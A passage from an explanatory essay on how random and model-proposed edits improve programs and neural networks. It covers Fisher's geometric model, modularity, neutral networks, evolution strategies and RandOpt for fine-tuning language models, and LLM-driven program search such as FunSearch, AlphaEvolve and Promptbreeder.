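where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

| Traits (*n*) | Distance (*z*) | Edit size (*r*) | Chance that the edit helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 31% |

The third row shows that edits of a fixed size help less often as the organism approaches the optimum, because more of them overshoot. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016) explains that edits have to shrink roughly in proportion to *z*/√*n* to keep a reasonable chance of helping.

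Very small edits help almost half the time, but each one gains very little. The formula implies that progress is fastest when *r* is about 1.2*z*/√*n*, a size at which 27% of edits help. If the search discards the rest, each attempt reduces the remaining distance by a fraction of about 0.2/*n* on average. Halving the distance takes about 340 attempts with 100 traits and about 34,000 with 10,000 traits, so extra traits slow the search even when every edit has the ideal size.

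These figures assume that an edit's total size doesn't depend on the number of traits. Alternatively, each edit could disturb every trait by a fixed average amount, so edits get larger as the number of traits grows. If that amount is about 0.01, the chance that an edit helps falls from 31% with 100 traits to 3 in 10 million with 1,000. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* describes a fixed total size as closer to Fisher's original version but apparently less well supported by evidence.

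*Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) uses a version of the model with one optimum, fitness that falls smoothly with distance from it, and mutations that each affect all traits to the same extent. These are strong assumptions, and programs can violate all of them. Many different programs can solve the same problem equally well, a single changed character can wipe out a function's whole output, and the score may stay flat until the program is exactly right. Neutral edits are common in real software, but the model has none because every edit moves the point. It also isn't clear what to count as a program's traits. The formula can't predict what share of edits will help a piece of code, but it shows why edits that disturb many things at once rarely help.

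### Confining an edit to one part

Pleiotropy is one gene's influence on several traits. Wagner and Altenberg argued that complex organisms can evolve only if pleiotropy is limited, and that modularity limits it. In a modular representation, each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function. Their example was the fruit fly gene *eyeless*. When researchers switched it on in a fly's wings, legs and antennae, complete eyes grew there, with corneas and light-sensitive cells. One genetic change produced whole eyes in new places and kept the relationships between their parts intact.

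Fisher's formula gives an estimate of how much it helps to confine each edit to one part of a program. Suppose a program has 10,000 traits divided into 100 equal parts, and every part is right except one, which is at distance 1 from its optimum. An edit of size 0.1 that disturbs all 10,000 traits helps about once in 3.5 million tries. If an edit of the same size changes only one randomly chosen part, it has a 1% chance of landing in the faulty part and then a 31% chance of helping, so about one edit in 320 helps. Confined edits help about 11,000 times as often because an edit to the faulty part no longer disturbs the 99 parts that already work.

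The gain from confining an edit to one part depends on where the errors are. If they are spread evenly over all 100 parts, each part is at distance 0.1, and an edit of size 0.1 to a single part again helps only 3 times in 10 million. In that case, confining the edit helps only if it also makes the edit smaller. An edit that changes each trait by the same amount but affects a hundredth as many traits has a tenth of the total size, and its chance of helping is back to 31%.

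EURISKO's narrow slots confined edits in this way, but an edit inside a slot can still be too large. Changing a threshold from "one in ten" to "nine in ten" changes only one number but may ruin the rule. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) uses a version of Fisher's model in which each mutation changes only one trait. In this model, about half of small changes would help, however many traits the organism had. Helpful mutations are much rarer than that, which implies that typical mutations overshoot the trait's best value.

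Lenat cut up EURISKO's rules by hand, but in 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed that evolution can produce modules by itself if the task keeps changing in a suitable way. They evolved circuits to compute functions such as (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*z* XOR *w*), where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. From time to time they switched the AND to OR and back. The circuits that evolved had separate parts for the two XORs and another part to combine the results, so adapting to a new goal took only a few changes.

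*Facilitated Variation* uses the same kind of experiment with circuits of NAND gates. A circuit's score was the share of all possible inputs for which it gave the right answer. When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits were not modular, even though the goal could be divided into two XORs and an OR. A fixed goal doesn't favor modularity, because a non-modular circuit that gives the right answers scores as well as a modular one. Evolution was also much faster in simulations when the goal changed, and *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) offers a possible explanation using a simplified mathematical model.

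Selection for fewer or shorter connections also produced modules in the networks studied in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, even when the environment stayed the same. Changing goals do not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks that adapted to targets set by a host or parasite. These networks produced new behaviour without becoming more modular, even when the contest involved only half of the target.

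### How neutral edits can lead somewhere

Neutral edits change which texts are one edit away, though they improve nothing directly. Biologists have studied this effect in RNA, a chain molecule that is built from four chemical letters and folds into a shape. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, computed the folded shape of every 12-letter sequence. The roughly 17 million sequences gave only 57 different shapes. Sequences with the same shape often formed large groups, called neutral networks, whose members were connected by single-letter changes. There were 645 of these networks.

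Some shapes have far more sequences than others. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* reports that, among 30-letter sequences made from only two of the letters, over 93% folded into the roughly one-tenth of shapes that were more common than average.

*Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* explains how the biologist Andreas Wagner (not the Wagner of Wagner and Altenberg) reconciled robustness with evolvability by distinguishing the robustness of a single sequence from the robustness of a shape. Robustness and evolvability seem to conflict because a sequence that keeps its shape after most edits rarely produces a new shape.

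A 12-letter sequence has 36 neighbours, because each letter can change to three others. Suppose that 27 of a robust sequence's neighbours keep its shape, but only nine of a fragile sequence's neighbours do. Nine edits to the robust sequence then produce a new shape, compared with 27 edits to the fragile one, so the fragile sequence is the better starting point for a single edit. But if the robust shape has a thousand connected sequences and the fragile shape has only ten, 9,000 edits lead out of the robust network and 270 lead out of the fragile one. A population that spreads through the robust network can reach more new shapes, provided that different parts of the network border on different shapes.

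In RNA, neutral edits, which change a sequence but not the shape it folds into, can bring new shapes within reach. Galván-López, Poli and colleagues (2011), in *Neutrality in evolutionary algorithms… What do we know?*, describe how Huynen and colleagues simulated walks made only of neutral edits. The number of new shapes found next to the path rose steadily as the walk went on. Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, noted that in the few molecular cases studied, shapes that more sequences fold into were both more robust and more evolvable.

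An improver can exploit a neutral network only if it keeps edits that leave the score unchanged. The line `if new_score > old_score` rejects these edits, so the search moves only when an edit raises the score. Changing `>` to `>=` also lets it drift among programs with equal scores.

*The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* argues that the network must also be well connected and extend across much of the space of possible texts. In its experiments with Avida, robust programs stayed more robust than their competitors for thousands of generations. In a simple environment, this gave them time to benefit from their greater evolvability before those competitors could take over. The experiments did not settle whether the same would happen in a more complex environment.

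Programs also need enough spare parts to allow neutral edits, which change a program without changing what it does. The blog post *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?* discusses Andreas Wagner's work on logic circuits, in which new functions were easy to reach with sixteen gates but not with four. It warns that a penalty for size could reduce a circuit to the gates it currently needs and leave too few neutral edits.

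None of this means that natural selection favours evolvability for its own sake. In one simulation that Wagner and Altenberg describe, selection changed how strongly mutations affected a trait, but this took about 4,000 generations and was much slower than the evolution of the trait itself. Wagner (2022) still considered it hard to establish whether evolvability can itself be an adaptation.

### The dispute over redundancy

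These findings encouraged programmers to make their own representations redundant, with many texts for each behaviour, so that more edits would be neutral. Some kinds of redundancy are clearly useless. If a program gains ten bits that nothing reads, each behaviour has 1,024 times as many texts, all connected by neutral edits, but edits can't produce any behaviour they couldn't produce before. Harvey and Thompson called this "useless junk" in 1996.

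Another simple scheme encodes each bit as three bits and takes the majority value. Half of all single flips are then neutral. The other half change the encoded bit, which a single flip could also do without the scheme, so the scheme acts mostly like a lower mutation rate.

This makes experiments hard to interpret, since a redundant representation may do better only because the chosen mutation rate was too high for the plain one. Several researchers had reported benefits from a more elaborate scheme, the random Boolean network, in which each bit of the solution depends on a small table and on three other bits whose positions can also mutate. Knowles and Watson (2002) compared it with a direct encoding at various mutation rates and found that, with a suitable rate, the direct encoding was at least as evolvable.

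The best-known claim in favour of neutrality came from Yu and Miller, who used Cartesian genetic programming, where edits to inactive nodes are neutral. On a task with three inputs, they found that more neutrality meant more successful runs, whatever the mutation rate. They then tried the much harder task of determining whether an even number of twelve inputs are true, and reported success in 55% of runs.

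The twelve-input task was a poor test. In one version, programs could use only EQ, which is true when its two inputs match. Any such program that leaves out even one input is right in exactly half of the 4,096 cases. No program scores between half and full marks, so the evaluator can't guide the search, and success depends on which programs the method happens to try. Collins (2006), in *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*, showed that the representation favoured programs that were too short. Simple random sampling without inactive code did considerably better. This undermines Yu and Miller's main example, but it doesn't show what neutrality does when the score can guide the search.

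Later work suggests that the answer depends on the problem. Doerr and colleagues mathematically analysed a simple search after adding a layer of solutions that all had the same score. One task was to turn every bit in a string into a 1, with a point for each 1. Higher scores always led towards the answer, and the flat layer made the search exponentially slower. In another task, higher scores led towards two wrong answers. The flat layer let the search ignore the scores, which cut the time needed from exponential to polynomial. But it made a similar task with only one wrong answer exponentially slower. Galván-López and colleagues also cite experiments by Beaudoin and colleagues in which neutrality made hard problems easier and easy ones harder.

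Rothlauf and Goldberg (2003) tried to explain which kinds of redundancy help. They called a representation synonymously redundant if the texts that produce the same behaviour are close together, as in the majority vote. Edits then have predictable effects and the search works well. If those texts are scattered, as with random Boolean networks, neighbouring texts behave very differently and the search resembles random guessing.

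Andreas Wagner's account requires neutral edits to bring new behaviours within reach, but Rothlauf and Goldberg reported that synonymous redundancy does not do this. Fonseca and Correia (2005) disagreed, and constructed redundant codes in which even a few extra bits connected each behaviour to more of the others. Correia (2015), in *A Study of Redundancy and Neutrality in Evolutionary Optimization*, still found no consensus on whether redundancy helps.

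## Are neural network weights easier to edit than code?

Most edits to code replace one symbol with another, and there is no symbol halfway between `<` and `>`. A neural network is mostly a list of numbers, called weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. The network's outputs vary continuously with the weights, so an edit to the weights can have as small an effect as its designer wants.

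Calculus can also show which way to change a weight. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and outputs *w* times its input. The weight is 1.5, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 6. The output is 4.5, so the squared error is 2.25. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (4.5 − 6) × 3 = −9, so raising *w* slightly reduces the error. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the weights. A single backward pass through a network computes it for millions of weights, and most modern networks learn this way rather than by random edits.

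Random edits are still useful when the score doesn't vary smoothly. For example, a robot either leaves a maze or doesn't, and a final answer is either right or wrong, so a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the score unchanged.

### Why random edits still break deep networks

Small changes to weights can compound from layer to layer. If each layer multiplies a signal by one weight and an edit raises every weight by 5%, the output more than doubles after 16 layers and grows about 130-fold after 100. A recurrent network feeds its own results back in at each step, so a change to one weight can compound over time. Random edits raise some weights and lower others, so their effects partly cancel, but a designer can't rely on that.

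Another problem is that some weights affect the output far more than others, so an edit size that suits one weight can ruin the network when applied to another, as Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) described in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*. Changing only a few weights at a time is safer, but tuning them all this way would take very many rounds.

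Their remedy was to measure how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. The program records some of the inputs that the network receives during a trial, and then calculates for each weight

*s* = √( Σₖ (average over the recorded inputs of |∂*y*ₖ/∂*w*|)² )

where *y*ₖ is the network's *k*th output. It draws a random change δ for the weight as usual, but applies δ/*s*. For example, if two weights have sensitivities of 10 and 0.1 and both draw a change of 0.05, the first changes by 0.005 and the second by 0.5. Each change then shifts the output by about 0.05. The calculation uses the gradient of the outputs, not of the error, so it shows how much each weight matters but not which direction is better.

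| Task | Network | Result of scaling by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a sequence of four bits has an odd number of 1s | Recurrent, about 1,300 weights | All versions were faster than ordinary mutation, which failed in 3 of 20 runs |
| Steer a robot through a maze | 16 hidden layers, 1,266 weights | One version succeeded in all 20 runs, and another did no better than ordinary mutation |
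| The same maze | 32, 64 or 101 layers, up to about a million weights | The best version succeeded significantly more often at every depth |
| Find a way through a maze from images of the nearby squares | 17 layers, 25,805 weights | Both versions tested succeeded consistently and in fewer trials |
| Find a way through a maze from first-person images | Recurrent, 20,573 weights | Both versions tested succeeded significantly more often |

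Lehman and colleagues tuned the overall mutation strength separately for each method, including ordinary mutation, so the gains don't simply come from a better edit size. They also applied each kind of mutation to finished solutions of the bit task, and the scaled edits preserved more performance. They did not report hit rates, but the search reached solutions faster with scaled edits, which suggests that these edits were more useful as well as safer.

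No version was best everywhere. The exact formula needs a separate backward pass for every recorded input. A version that needs less computation adds up the gradients first, so positive and negative effects can cancel and make a sensitive weight look insensitive. It was no better than ordinary mutation in the 16-layer maze network but was the best version tested in the larger networks. Lehman and colleagues could not say which features of a task favour which version. A simpler method, which scaled the whole edit up or down instead of adjusting each weight separately, did badly in the maze.

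### Adding neurons without breaking the network

Changing the structure of a network is more like editing code, because a network can't have half a neuron. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) describes structural edits that leave the network's function unchanged. To widen a layer, a program can copy a neuron and halve the weights on the connections leading out of both copies. If the original passed on its value with a weight of 0.6, each copy uses 0.3 and the next layer receives the same total. To deepen the network, the program can insert a layer that passes its inputs on unchanged.

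These edits are neutral at first, but training can then adjust the larger network's weights separately. Chen and colleagues designed Net2Net to avoid training each larger network from scratch, and they used gradients for the later training. They used the method to add depth to an image classifier, which then set a new record on ImageNet, a standard test.

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2001) introduced NEAT, a method that evolves both the structure and the weights of neural networks. It starts with minimal networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. A new connection often lowers the score until later mutations adjust its weight, so an improver that compared all networks directly would discard most new structures too early. NEAT therefore groups networks with similar structures into species. Networks compete mainly within their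 own species, which gives a new structure time to improve.

NEAT also makes it safer to combine two networks. If one network has hidden neurons A, B and C, and another has the same neurons in the order C, B and A, taking the first two from the first network and the third from the second gives A, B and A, and C is lost. NEAT labels each structural addition when it first appears. *NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT)* explains that these labels, called historical markings, line up genes with the same origin. Stanley and Miikkulainen reported that NEAT beat the best fixed-structure method on a difficult control task. They credited the gain to the labels, the species and the small starting networks.

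### Fine-tuning language models with random edits

Language models have billions of weights, which seemed far too many for random edits to work. Developers pretrain a model to predict text, using gradients, and then fine-tune it for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and gradients make the rewarded ones more likely. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) replaced reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy.

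In each round, their program made 30 edited versions of the model by adding a small random number to every weight. It scored each version and converted the scores to *Z* values, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. It then combined all 30 edits:

new weights = old weights + (α/*N*) × Σ *Z*ᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the *i*th random edit, *N* is 30 and α sets the size of the step. The update moves the model towards edits with high scores and away from edits with low scores. Earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 or more versions per round for networks with only a few million weights.

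The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with model sizes in billions of weights.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
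| Qwen2.5, 3 | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Later comparisons disagree about the size of this advantage. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) used equal amounts of training computation and found similarly large gaps on Countdown for three of six models. For example, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights reached 55.6% with the evolution strategy and at most 35.3% with reinforcement learning. This check was not fully independent, because Gan also co-authored the earlier study. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared the evolution strategy with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on two models. Their scores were within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other, and the evolution strategy was not ahead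 on Countdown. The paper suggests that differences in the GRPO code, settings or scoring could explain the disagreement. Random edits therefore look competitive on these tasks, but the large gaps in the table may partly reflect weak reinforcement learning runs.

The evolution strategy also damaged other abilities. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights forgot significantly more than under GRPO, apparently because its changes were larger and affected more of the weights. But when Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers, the evolution strategy changed the model's behaviour only about half as much as GRPO did for a similar reward. These tests used different models and measures, so it isn't clear how general the forgetting is.

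The number of versions needed per round also varies. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a 0.5-billion-weight model eventually got worse with 8 or 16 versions but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, 16 versions did nearly as well as 64. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the reward as another cause, because a finely graded score distinguishes two edits that both get the same answer wrong. It also cites the conversion to *Z* values, which with only two versions are always 1 and −1, whether the scores differ greatly or hardly at all.

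### Progress with a hit rate of zero

It is surprising that 30 edits are enough, because in a space of 7 billion dimensions almost every random edit is nearly at right angles to the best direction, as in Fisher's model. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from this that the basic method becomes ineffective and unstable in large models. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the combined update moves about √(*d*/*N*) times as far sideways as in the helpful direction, where *d* is the number of weights and *N* is the number of edits. For 7 billion weights and 30 edits, that is about 15,000 times as far. The sideways movement does little harm if the score is sensitive to only a few directions, and *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* cites evidence that this is true of fine-tuning.

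Dailey and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Qiu, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. At first, many of the edited versions beat the original. Partway through training, nearly all 30 versions in each round scored worse, but the combined update kept improving the model.

This is possible because the edits are all almost the same length, so each lowers the score by roughly the same amount just by moving away from a good model. The remaining differences between scores show which directions are better. The combined update is much shorter than a single edit because movements outside the helpful direction largely cancel. In the simplest mathematical model of these experiments, using their settings, the update is about one-eleventh as long as an edit but keeps about half of an edit's typical movement along the helpful direction. If the damage from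 moving away grows with the square of the distance, the update does less than a hundredth as much damage as a single edit.

Smaller edits produced more versions that beat the original, but training was slower because noise obscured the differences between scores. Keeping only the best edit in each round and shrinking it also worked, though less well than combining all 30. An improver that averages edits can therefore make progress even if no single edit beats the original, as long as the scores rank the directions correctly. Weights have this advantage over code because 30 damaged copies of a Python function can't be averaged into a better one.

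### How many random edits help a pretrained model?

The averaging effect does not depend on pretraining, since Dailey and colleagues also saw it in a 60,000-weight image network that started from random weights. But pretraining could also raise the hit rate, the share of random edits that improve the model. Gan and Isola tested this by adding random noise to Qwen2.5 models and measuring the share of edited versions that improved by at least a given margin. That share rose with model size for every margin they tried.

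As models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the share of edited versions that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. These figures include ties, so they count neutral edits as well as improvements. Most of the improvements were specialised, and the edits that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others.

Gan and Isola used these edits in a method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 edited versions of a model, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers to each new question. On Countdown, this raised the score of OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, from 64.8% to 85.0%, compared with 71.0% for an evolution strategy and 68.5% for GRPO. RandOpt had an advantage in this comparison because it used 50 answers per question and the other methods used one. When the other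 methods also took a majority vote of 50 answers, they reached about 79%.

Some of the gains also came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-weight model corrected earlier mathematical errors on 12.3% of all questions. On another 19.0%, it had already found the right number, and only the format of its answer improved.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, challenged the explanation by reproducing the gains without changing the weights. They gave each version of the model a fixed random preference for some words (or parts of words) over others, then selected the best versions and took a vote, as RandOpt does. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised OLMo 3's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while editing the weights raised it to 74.7%. With 5,000 versions for each method, the results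 were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

Ordinary random sampling followed by a vote scored 92.1% on Countdown, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for sampling and voting. Varied answers, selection and voting can therefore produce most of the gain, so RandOpt's scores are weak evidence for hidden experts among the nearby weights. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful structure may still exist among those weights. Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, adds that experts may not be easy to find even if they are common.

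Tests on models without pretraining give better evidence that pretraining matters. RandOpt scored close to zero on untrained language models of every size. Gan and Isola also tested small networks on continuing curves, making 1,000 random edits to each network. Without pretraining, none of the edited networks continued a straight line well. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, different edits produced different kinds of curve, and some fitted the line. A network pretrained only on lines already fitted the line, so edits didn't improve the fit.

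Pretraining seems to create a representation in which random edits are often useful, much as Lisp did for AM. In both cases, the edits mostly select or recombine what the representation already makes easy to express. Gradient-based training first had to produce the pretrained weights, and RandOpt's gains levelled off with larger models and more edits. Gan and Isola left open whether such edits can produce skills far beyond those of the original model.

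*Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) uses a different edit size for each group of weights instead of a single size for all of them, and bases these sizes partly on sensitivity. This applies the idea behind safe mutations to pretrained models.

### Models that write their own training data

A model can also change its weights by choosing what to learn from. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a new passage and writes its own training material, called a self-edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on this material then changes the weights. If the updated model does better on a test, reinforcement learning makes similar self-edits more likely. Gradients determine the changes to the weights, so these aren't random, but the model learns by trial and error which training material helps.

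SEAL worked on individual edits, but performance on earlier tasks gradually declined over a series of them. SEAL was not trained to retain old knowledge. The same weights store many facts and skills, so an update for one passage can damage what the model learned from another. Small losses compound over many updates, as they do with untested edits to code. EURISKO's slots set a boundary around each edit, but an ordinary network has no such boundary between facts.

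One remedy is to test the model after each edit. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that checks each update for forgetting, then accepts it, rejects it or makes it smaller. *Self-Adapting Language Models* suggests that the model could write test questions about each passage while it still has the text, so that later updates could be checked against them. The tests protect only the knowledge they cover, and nobody can list all the knowledge in a large model. Agents that edit only the code around a frozen model avoid this kind of forgetting because the model's weights never change.

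## What changes when a language model proposes the edits?

A frozen language model can also be the mutation operator for ordinary code. Lenat's slots, Koza's trees and Spector's Push all build knowledge about sensible edits into the way programs are represented. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains that genetic programming usually restricts its operators to useful actions, such as adding a whole if/else block, whereas a language model has already learned from human text which pieces of code go together. Because the operator contains this knowledge, the program can stay in a language such as Python.

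The function that counts even numbers needed a library of twenty interchangeable tests before a random edit could safely make it count primes. A language model can make the same edit without the library, because its training text contained many programs that test for primes. It also rarely misspells keywords such as `for`. The evaluator still has to run the new version to determine whether the edit helps.

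### Fixing several bugs with one edit

Joel Lehman, who had earlier worked on safe mutations for neural networks, introduced this approach with colleagues in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They used a diff model, a language model trained on changes to code. A diff lists the lines that a change removes and adds, and programmers usually save it with a short description called a commit message. The model takes a program and a commit message and writes a diff that makes the described change.

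The researchers compared this operator with standard genetic programming mutation on a short Python function that determines whether four bits contain an odd number of 1s. They added one to five bugs to the function and measured how often a single edit fixed them all. Standard mutation's success rate fell steeply with each extra bug, and with five bugs it was 0 in 100,000 attempts. The diff model's success rate fell much less steeply.

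Random repairs become rare this quickly because the chances of repairing each bug multiply. The model can work out all five repairs from what the function should do, so it doesn't have to find each one by chance. The task suited the model, though, because functions of this kind are common in programming exercises, so its training data probably contained many correct versions.

CarperAI's *Diff Models* (2023) repeated the test with openly released models and added a harder one, with 1,000 real and artificial bugs in Python code. The best diff model repaired 4.8% of them on the first attempt, compared with 4.5% for the general code model it was built from, so training on diffs made little difference. Both figures are probably too low, because a repair counted only if its text exactly matched the correct version. Training on just the lines near each change, instead of the whole file, made the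 model significantly worse, probably because it could no longer see the function that the change belonged to.

In the main experiment of *Evolution through Large Models*, the diff model edited Python programs that describe walking robots for the Sodarace simulator. For each edit, the system chose a general commit message at random from a fixed set. It stored the results with MAP-Elites, a method that groups programs by traits such as the robot's size and keeps the best program in each group. This produced hundreds of thousands of programs for working robots. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on edits that MAP-Elites had accepted, which improved its later edits.

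### One cycle of FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical constructions using a pretrained language model and an automatic evaluator. It includes the evaluator because language models often produce plausible but false statements (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*).

One of their problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each with *n* coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. This simplified code builds one:

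```
def build(n):
    chosen = []
    for p in sorted(all_points(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if makes_no_line(p, chosen):
            chosen.append(p)
    return chosen
```

The model may rewrite only `priority`, a function that gives each point a score. The rest of the code, called the skeleton, stays fixed. The skeleton tries the points from the highest score to the lowest and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. Any `priority` function that runs therefore produces a valid cap set, and the evaluator only has to count its points.

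FunSearch keeps earlier programs in a database, divided into groups called islands. In each cycle, it picks an island and samples two programs from it, favouring those with high scores. It puts both into a prompt, with the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, followed by the first line of version 2. The model writes the rest of version 2. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result. Otherwise, FunSearch stores the program and its score in the same island. From time to time, it clears the islands with the lowest scores and restarts them with good programs from the others.

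Because the prompt contains two programs, the model can combine them, as Koza's crossover did by swapping branches. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) applied this idea to bit strings, formulas, English sentences and Python code, without designing a separate operator for each.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. It succeeded in only 4 of 140 runs. The maximum size of a cap set in *n* dimensions grows roughly like *c*ⁿ for some constant *c*. Romera-Paredes (2024) reported in a keynote that FunSearch had raised the best known lower bound on *c* from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

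FunSearch was more consistent on bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and a program must immediately put each into a bin. The model edited the rule that chooses the bin. In all ten runs, the new rule beat the two standard ones. The new rules used an average of 0.44% more bins than a calculated minimum, compared with 3.90% for the better of the standard rules. The test had 10,000 items, twice as many as in the examples used in the search, so the rules had not simply adapted to one size of problem.

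### What each part of FunSearch contributes

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes the effects of removing or replacing parts of the system. The task was to find an admissible set, which mathematicians can use to build large cap sets. The full-sized set had 3,003 members.

| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found the full set, out of 5 |
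|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island | 0 |
| The original prompt every time, with no evolution | 0 |
| No skeleton | 0 |
| StarCoder, another language model, instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 |

With only five runs, the difference between two successes and one, or even none, could be due to chance. The average size of the sets is more informative. By that measure, the skeleton and the evolution of prompts mattered most among the parts around the model. StarCoder did only slightly worse than Codey and still found sets large enough to improve on earlier results.

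The random operator inserted new calculations, deleted old ones and swapped their inputs or operators. The researchers tuned it to make FunSearch's best programs reachable, but kept finding operations they had left out. After more than 50 million programs, the best set it had found was still at least 240 members short, or at most 92% of the full size. This was better than the researchers had expected, and they credited the skeleton and the evolutionary search, but closing the remaining gap took the language model.

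The researchers also improved the representation during the project. FunSearch found a complete set for a smaller version of the problem in three of five runs. All three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of complete sets are. The researchers noticed this and restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made it feasible to find the 3,003-member set. Lenat had recommended the same two remedies for AM's long definitions, better primitives and a human expert working alongside the program.

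### Larger edits and slower tests

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can edit much more than one short function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle like FunSearch's, and the code can be in any programming language. Its archive uses islands or MAP-Elites to keep both programs that score well and programs that differ in features such as length.

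AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to use 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It edited the program that searched for a multiplication method, rather than the method itself. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of multiplications for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved it for 14.

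*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to edit a program that calculates an upper bound on how fast the work of multiplying very large matrices grows with their size. Each run took about five hours on a single graphics processor, so one processor could test about five programs a day. By comparison, FunSearch generated about two million programs to find the admissible set with 3,003 members. An evaluator this slow is practical only if a fairly large share of the edits are useful. The AlphaEvolve search saved work by starting each new program from the best solution its parent had found.

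Small rounding errors could make an invalid bound look like a record, so the researchers converted the final solution to exact fractions and rechecked every condition separately from the score that had guided the search.

Results from *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, give some idea of what the archive and the prompt add. The system packed circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. With 26 circles, a simpler version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the complete system. With 32, only the complete system beat AlphaEvolve. Including other good programs in the prompt as inspiration, using MAP-Elites, and the way programs moved between islands all affected the results.

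*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested the value of outside knowledge. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, a system that relied only on the language model's knowledge raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797. Later edits did not improve on the best program from the first generation. When the system could also search for relevant research, the score reached 0.815.

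### Instructions that edit instructions

*Promptbreeder* (2023) applies the same cycle to plain sentences. It evolves task-prompts, which are instructions to a language model, such as "Solve the problem and check each step." A mutation-prompt is an instruction for changing a task-prompt, such as "Rewrite this so that a child could follow it." Given both, the model writes a new task-prompt. The evaluator then tests how well the model answers questions using the new task-prompt.

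Promptbreeder also edits the mutation-prompts:

*M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*)

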